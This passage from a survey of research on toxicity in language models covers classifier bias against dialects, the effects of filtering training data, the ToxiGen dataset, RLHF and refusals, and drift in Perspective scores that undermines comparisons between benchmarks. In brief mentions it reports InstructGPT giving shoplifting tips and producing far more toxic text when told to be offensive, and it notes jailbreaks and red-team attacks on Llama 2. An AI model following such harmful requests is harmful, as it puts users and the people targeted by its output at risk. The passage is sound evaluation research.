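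Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments behind all these methods. Crowd workers who don't know AAE often misread it as offensive. And since a lot of real abuse targets minorities, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear in a large share of the toxic examples. A classifier can learn to treat the dialect and these words as signs of toxicity, and a model steered by that classifier then avoids the dialect and the topics along with the abuse. They cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam. They also expect AAE speakers would have to switch dialect to get good answers from a detoxified model.

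They propose better instructions for raters, more detailed labels, and training methods that discount known biases in the data, but note that careful labelling is expensive and that the best debiasing methods still worked poorly. Welbl and colleagues also call for less biased classifiers. They would divide toxicity into sub-types, each with its own test set, and report the loss on different topics and dialects alongside the toxicity scores.

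### Should developers filter toxic training data at all?

Developers still filter training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of "not safe for work" content among its safety measures. How much this distorts the data depends on the filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to web pages and counted the mentions of named people that were removed. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of the difference comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women removed. Perspective with a threshold of 0.8 affected all groups fairly equally, but it removed only 0.11% to 0.13% of each group's mentions. DeepMind's much lower thresholds changed the model's behaviour and did the damage described above.

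*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of the training data made 1.5-billion-parameter models produce less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising it. Removing the most toxic 24% of C4 also lowered average performance on question answering by 2%. Having less data is probably not the whole reason, because removing 27% of C4 for poor quality raised performance by 1.2%. The models that were best at recognising toxicity were trained on data with the *least* toxic documents removed.

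In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that toxic training data can make a model easier to detoxify later. They reason that when a network has limited capacity, its representations of rare concepts overlap with those of unrelated ones, so suppressing a rare concept disturbs the others. A model that has seen plenty of toxic text should represent toxicity more separately. To test this, they trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the total, and then applied several detoxification methods. The table compares no 4chan text with 10%, which they consider the best proportion. Toxicity is the Perspective score, from 0 to 100, for continuations of RealToxicityPrompts.

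| Method | Toxicity, C4 only | Loss, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 2.60 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 2.62 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 2.63 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 2.72 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 2.88 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 28.0 | 2.68 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
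| Preference training (DPO) | 29.7 | 2.71 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Steering here means shifting the output of 30 attention heads away from toxicity. The 4chan model is less toxic than the clean model at every steering strength, but its loss is also higher, so it is fairer to compare settings with similar loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model then give similar toxicity scores (14.3 and 13.3). Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, provides much stronger support. It more than halved the toxicity of the 4chan model and barely changed that of the clean one, at nearly the same loss. The advantage of steering looked larger on prompts from ToxiGen, but Perspective also scored those continuations, and it is poor at recognising the implicit hostility that such prompts invite.

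Li and colleagues call their answer to the filtering question definitive, which is too strong for a study of one small model and one very unusual forum. Other work does point the same way. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured how often a 1.7-billion-parameter model complied with harmful requests after safety training and further training on arithmetic problems. Pretraining on only the safest web pages raised the rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding unsafe pages that another model had rewritten with explanations and context lowered it to 33.6%, and also adding examples of refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. *Detoxification for LLM* likewise proposes rewriting toxic training text instead of deleting it.

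Filtering appears to work better against dangerous knowledge than against toxicity. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats, and their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to restore that knowledge. They suspect this is because a model can't reconstruct precise scientific facts that were missing from its training data, but needs very little information to produce insults. Filtering may also become less damaging to a model's other abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge with less of this damage by filtering single tokens rather than whole documents, but they didn't test this on toxicity.

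### Toxicity without toxic words

Implicit toxicity is demeaning text that contains no slurs or profanity, such as a calm remark that some ethnic group is good at sport and little else. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) give examples of such remarks that Perspective and other classifiers missed, and of harmless sentences, including one condemning racism, that classifiers flagged. To provide better training data, they had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them meant to be toxic. Only 1.8% of the statements had explicit terms from a word list.

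The team started with harmless sentences from blogs and news articles and demeaning ones from hate forums and Reddit. They added the best of GPT-3's imitations until they had 20 to 50 examples of each kind per group. Each prompt listed five examples, and GPT-3 wrote a similar one. The team gave each new statement its prompt's label, toxic or benign, without checking that the label fit.

For about 5% of the statements they used a method called ALICE, which adds a classifier, HateBERT, to the choice of words. It ranks candidate texts by

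0.5 × log P(next token, by GPT-3) + 0.5 × log P(chosen label, by HateBERT)

ALICE is designed to collect sentences that its classifier, HateBERT, mislabels. It searches for continuations that GPT-3 assigns a high probability and that HateBERT labels "benign" if the prompt is toxic, or "toxic" if the prompt is benign.

Fine-tuning on ToxiGen improved two classifiers on three sets of toxic and harmless text written by people. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.67 and from 0.47 to 0.66 on the three sets. The other classifier, based on RoBERTa, gained 0.05 to 0.09. Both classifiers started low and remained unreliable on implicit toxicity. HateBERT reached 0.96 on ToxiGen's test statements, but those came from the same generator as the training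 data.

The inherited labels are also noisy. Hartvigsen and colleagues took 62 toxic prompts and generated one statement from each with ordinary sampling and one with ALICE. People judged 67.7% of the ordinary statements toxic but only 40.3% of the ALICE ones, which suggests that ALICE had often detoxified the text instead of disguising it. In a larger sample of 8,960 statements, they judged 57.9% of the ordinary statements toxic and 66.9% of the ALICE ones. The larger sample didn't use matching prompts, which may account for the reversal. For both methods in both samples, people did not judge at least three in ten of the statements labelled toxic to be toxic. In the larger sample, HateBERT missed 27% of the toxic statements from ordinary sampling and 59% of those from ALICE, which shows that a classifier's score can fall far without the text improving.

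## How did later safety work use the benchmark, and can its scores be compared?

Google, OpenAI and Meta tested new models on RealToxicityPrompts or ToxiGen between 2021 and 2023. The models OpenAI and Meta tested included early assistants trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Scores fell a long way over those years, but figures from different papers are mostly not comparable because each developer ran the tests differently and Jigsaw retrained Perspective without always announcing it.

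### From continuing text to answering requests

A raw language model continues whatever text it receives, and DExperts and similar methods make those continuations less toxic. RLHF instead trains a model to give answers that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT.

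They first trained GPT-3 on example answers written by hired labellers, using about 13,000 prompts. The labellers then ranked several model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which answers they would prefer. Finally, the model practised on 31,000 prompts while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its parameters to increase

r(x, y) − β × log( P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x) )

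Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, P_old is the model before this last stage, and β is a constant (0.02). The second term penalises the model for moving too far from P_old as training raises its reward.

In theory, the best model under this formula has P_new ∝ P_old × e^(r/β). DExperts also multiplies the original model's probabilities by a factor, but one token at a time, using two small models trained on comments. In RLHF the factor depends on what people think of the whole answer, and they may well prefer one that declines the request.

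InstructGPT was not yet good at refusing harmful requests. When asked how to shoplift, it offered tips, which Ouyang and colleagues attributed to prioritising helpfulness in the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-4 more deliberately to refuse. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 itself used a written rubric to classify answers as good refusals, evasive refusals, disallowed content or safe answers. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. GPT-4 complied with disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

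Refusals make toxicity scores harder to interpret. A polite refusal scores close to zero, so a model that refused every prompt would look almost perfect. Google gave empty continuations a score of 0 when it tested its GLaM model in 2021, reasoning that they could represent a chatbot declining to respond. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reports that the models sometimes declined to continue toxic prompts.

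### What the developers reported

GLaM was still a raw language model, and the toxicity of its continuations closely followed that of the prompts. The human-written continuations didn't show this pattern. Google's researchers took the difference as a sign that large models sometimes follow their prompts too closely.

OpenAI tested InstructGPT on 5,000 prompts spread evenly over the toxicity scale, with three kinds of instruction. The table gives the average Perspective score for the 175-billion-parameter models.

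| Instruction before the prompt | GPT-3 | Example answers only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

RLHF had mainly made InstructGPT better at following instructions. Without an instruction, it was no less toxic than GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, its average toxicity score was 16% lower than GPT-3's, which the paper's summary describes as about 25% fewer toxic outputs, presumably by counting texts above a threshold. When instructed to be offensive, it was far more toxic than GPT-3.

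Human ratings for 1,729 prompts confirmed the results both without an instruction and with the respectful instruction. Raters judged the model trained only on example answers to be the least toxic, but they also liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many of these continuations were very short or degenerate.

A year later, OpenAI reported a much larger improvement. GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports results on ToxiGen instead. The 70-billion-parameter model produced toxic text 24.60% of the time before safety training and 0.01% after it. The 7-billion version's rate fell from 21.25% to 0.00%.

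The chat models could still produce harmful text despite these near-zero figures. When Meta had people attack the 7-billion-parameter model with their own prompts, each person found about 1.8 successful prompts an hour at first and 0.45 after several rounds of retraining. These rates cover all prohibited content, not only toxicity. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) used different prompts and classed 6.3% of the same chat model's outputs as toxic, against 9.3% for the version without safety training. Meta's result of 0.00% therefore seems to depend heavily on the prompts and the classifier.

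### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run this kind of test. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tested seven open models on the prompts from DecodingTrust. With toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 98.75% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 62.79% for the version trained to follow instructions. With non-toxic prompts, the figures were 20.33% and 2.58%. Small base models were evidently as likely to produce toxic text as GPT-2 had been, and training them as assistants reduced toxicity by a much larger proportion on non-toxic prompts than on toxic ones.

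Some recent safety documents from developers emphasise other tests and safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes training on examples of correct refusals, a reminder of the safety policy in every request, and filters on user input. A 2026 safety card from NVIDIA lists evaluations with AEGIS v2, Garak, RTVLM and VLGuard, along with the company's own datasets on child safety and dehumanisation. It names neither RealToxicityPrompts nor ToxiGen. These two documents fit a shift in interest from accidental insults to deliberate misuse, but they can't establish that developers in general have dropped the older tests.

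*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) uses Perspective to score the toxicity of models' answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Open and proprietary models had similar average scores.

### Did this research lead to RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is older than RealToxicityPrompts. Researchers developed it for simulated robots and Atari games in work published in 2017, and were using it to improve text summaries by 2019. Ouyang and colleagues present InstructGPT as a direct continuation of that work. They cite RealToxicityPrompts among several studies of harmful output and use it as one of their tests, but their main aim was a model that follows instructions. Toxicity research provided part of the motivation and a way to measure progress, but there's no good evidence that it led researchers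 to adopt RLHF.

Its influence on training data is better documented. Meta's researchers chose not to filter toxic text out of Llama 2's training data, citing the DeepMind study and the work on minority voices described in the previous section. They wanted to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups and to keep the model useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech. They also report that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer examples during safety training. Their classifier scored only about 0.2% of the documents as toxic, so there was little to remove.

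### One benchmark, several tests

GPT-3's results differ between papers that nominally use the same benchmark. Gehman and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 87% for toxic prompts and 50% for non-toxic ones. DecodingTrust reports 100% and 31% for the largest GPT-3 model. DecodingTrust used only some of the prompts, and Perspective had changed in the meantime.

Other teams also changed the procedure. DeepMind, in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), kept the 25 continuations per prompt but used only a tenth of the prompts to save computing time. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark that tests many models the same way, uses five continuations per prompt.

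| Test | Prompts | Continuations per prompt | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | about 99,000 | 25 | Based on the worst of 25 |
| *Scaling Language Models* | about 10,000 | 25 | Based on the worst of 25 |
| GLaM | 10,000 | 25 | Toxicity at each level of prompt toxicity |
| InstructGPT | 5,000 | 1 | Average score |
| HELM | 1,000 | 5 | Share of continuations that are toxic |

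OpenAI reports 0.73% for GPT-4 but doesn't say how many continuations it generated per prompt. If the figure is the share of single continuations that were toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 could be as high as 1 − (1 − 0.0073)^25, or about 17%. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5's 6.48% could correspond to 81%. In that case, comparing 0.73% with GPT-2's 48% would greatly exaggerate the progress.

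Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, found that HELM's default settings can make a model produce the same continuation five times. HELM then counts identical toxic texts once but still divides by five. A model that gave the same toxic continuation all five times for every prompt would therefore score 20% instead of 100%.

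Even the names of the metrics are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues define toxicity probability as the average score over many outputs. But for the raw Llama model they report a toxicity probability of 98.75% and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84, and an average can't be higher than the maximum. They probably used the original calculation but described it wrongly.

### Scores that changed after publication

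Two teams that follow the same procedure can get different results if they use Perspective at different times. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the whole RealToxicityPrompts dataset with Perspective in February 2023, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They call this a 49% fall, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat the figure, but the counts give 46%. Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored 0.75 or more, only about 5,200 still did.

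Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about internet-of-things products dropped from 0.78 to 0.02. Only 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic, and the largest increases were for swearwords in unusual spellings or compounds. The newer Perspective was probably a better classifier, but a model scored in 2023 is still hard to compare with one scored in 2020.

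Outdated prompt labels cause a further error. Most researchers score new continuations with the current version of Perspective but still divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic by their 2020 scores. Many of the prompts labeled toxic are non-toxic by the current standard, so models appear to handle toxic prompts better than they do. When Pozzobon and colleagues updated both sets of scores, the models' measured toxicity went up again.

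They also rescored the output of all 37 models in HELM, which was then about six months old. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place (first place is the least toxic), although its share of toxic continuations only fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. After rescoring, the models in 23rd and 34th place were about one percentage point apart. The least toxic models stayed near the top, so the ranking still separated very different models.

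The drift in Perspective's scores was large compared with the improvements that detoxification papers report. Expected maximum toxicity for UDDIA, a method published only months earlier, dropped from 0.332 to 0.236 when the same output was rescored. A newer method could therefore appear better than earlier ones just because their scores were copied from old papers and Perspective had since begun to rate text as less toxic.

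Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' continuations with the scores and the scoring date, and rescore other people's continuations instead of copying old results. They advise researchers to assume that scores are out of date if the continuations are not public. They recommend that benchmarks such as HELM keep a fixed set of texts, rescore it whenever a model is added, and rescore everything if the scores for that set have changed. They also ask companies to number the versions of their classifiers and announce updates.

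### What a score means

The drift in Perspective scores is also evidence against Gehman and colleagues' reading of them as probabilities. If each score were the true probability that a prompt is toxic, the average score would equal the expected share of toxic prompts. The average fell from 0.29 in 2020 to 0.19 in 2023, which would mean a drop from about 29,000 toxic prompts to about 19,000. At least one version must have been badly calibrated on this dataset, unless the share of prompts that people consider toxic fell by about a third in under three years.

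As the first section explained, Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on an even mix of toxic and non-toxic comments. (They cite documentation from 2017, which may not describe every later version.) If a score s is correct for an even mix, then in a body of text with a true toxic share of π, the odds that a text is toxic are

s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

These odds always rise with s, so the correction never reverses the order of two texts from the same source. The objection therefore mainly undermines absolute claims, such as that a given percentage of a model's output is toxic. It matters less for comparisons between models scored at the same time, whereas drift undermines comparisons directly.

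In their review of 241 papers, they also dispute the part of Jigsaw's definition about driving people out of a discussion. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, and a study in which toxic Twitter conversations attracted more replies. These findings are compatible with the definition, because a comment can drive away its target while attracting onlookers. But they show that the effect depends on the reader, which a single score for a text can't represent. Tests of language models usually involve no discussion to leave, so a score is at best a guess about how people would react if somebody posted the text.

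### Is the testing circular?

In the review, 61 papers used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. Hartmann and colleagues argue that using one tool for both jobs hides its mistakes. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect as toxic, filtering removes the dialect from the training data, the model then writes less of it, and the model's Perspective scores improve.

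Some experiments did use Perspective for both training and evaluation. Gehman and colleagues used it to select clean web pages for further training and then to grade the result, and DeepMind did the same with its training filter. But Hartmann and colleagues are wrong to list DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective's scores. Its two small models were trained on Jigsaw's human ratings, which probably share some biases with Perspective, but that is a weaker problem than using Perspective to evaluate a model trained on its own labels. DeepMind's output filter used a separate classifier.

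Further training on clean pages (DAPT) did better relative to the other methods when the results were rescored with a later version of Perspective. If DAPT had only taught GPT-2 to avoid the mistakes of the 2020 version, its advantage should have shrunk, because Jigsaw had since corrected some of them. This is weak evidence that DAPT reduced toxicity, since the two versions had a lot in common. Human ratings are better evidence, and people also found the output of DExperts and of DeepMind's filtered models less toxic than that of the unaltered models. The improvements are therefore partly real, but Perspective's scores alone can't show how large they are.

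### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026. It says that AI capabilities have evolved, that there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind, and that it wants to work on new challenges. It will not help users move to another service. From January 2027, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score new models or rescore old ones.

Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between May and August 2026 and recorded the time of each query, since Perspective has no version numbers. The archive contains scores and identifiers but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets. Researchers can use it to check how a new classifier differs from the last version of Perspective on the same texts, but not to score new continuations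 or recover scores from earlier versions.

The existing alternatives each solve only part of the problem:

- Detoxify is an open classifier, so researchers can keep a copy that never changes. But its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, and it has inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. They warn that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the tone. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.
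- OpenAI's moderation service is free and has thirteen fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it at any time, so scores could drift just as Perspective's did.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open language models that judge a text by a written policy in the prompt. Researchers can state exactly what they mean by toxicity, but two teams with different policies will get different results.

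Hartmann and colleagues object that people rarely keep track of versions of these policies, though a team can fix this by publishing its policy along with the exact model it used. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions. They also want a replacement for Perspective that no single company controls, and that nobody uses both to label training data and to grade the resulting models. The main obstacle is funding, because a classifier needs regular checking as language changes and research grants don't last long. For the older results, Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's past models and its instructions to raters.
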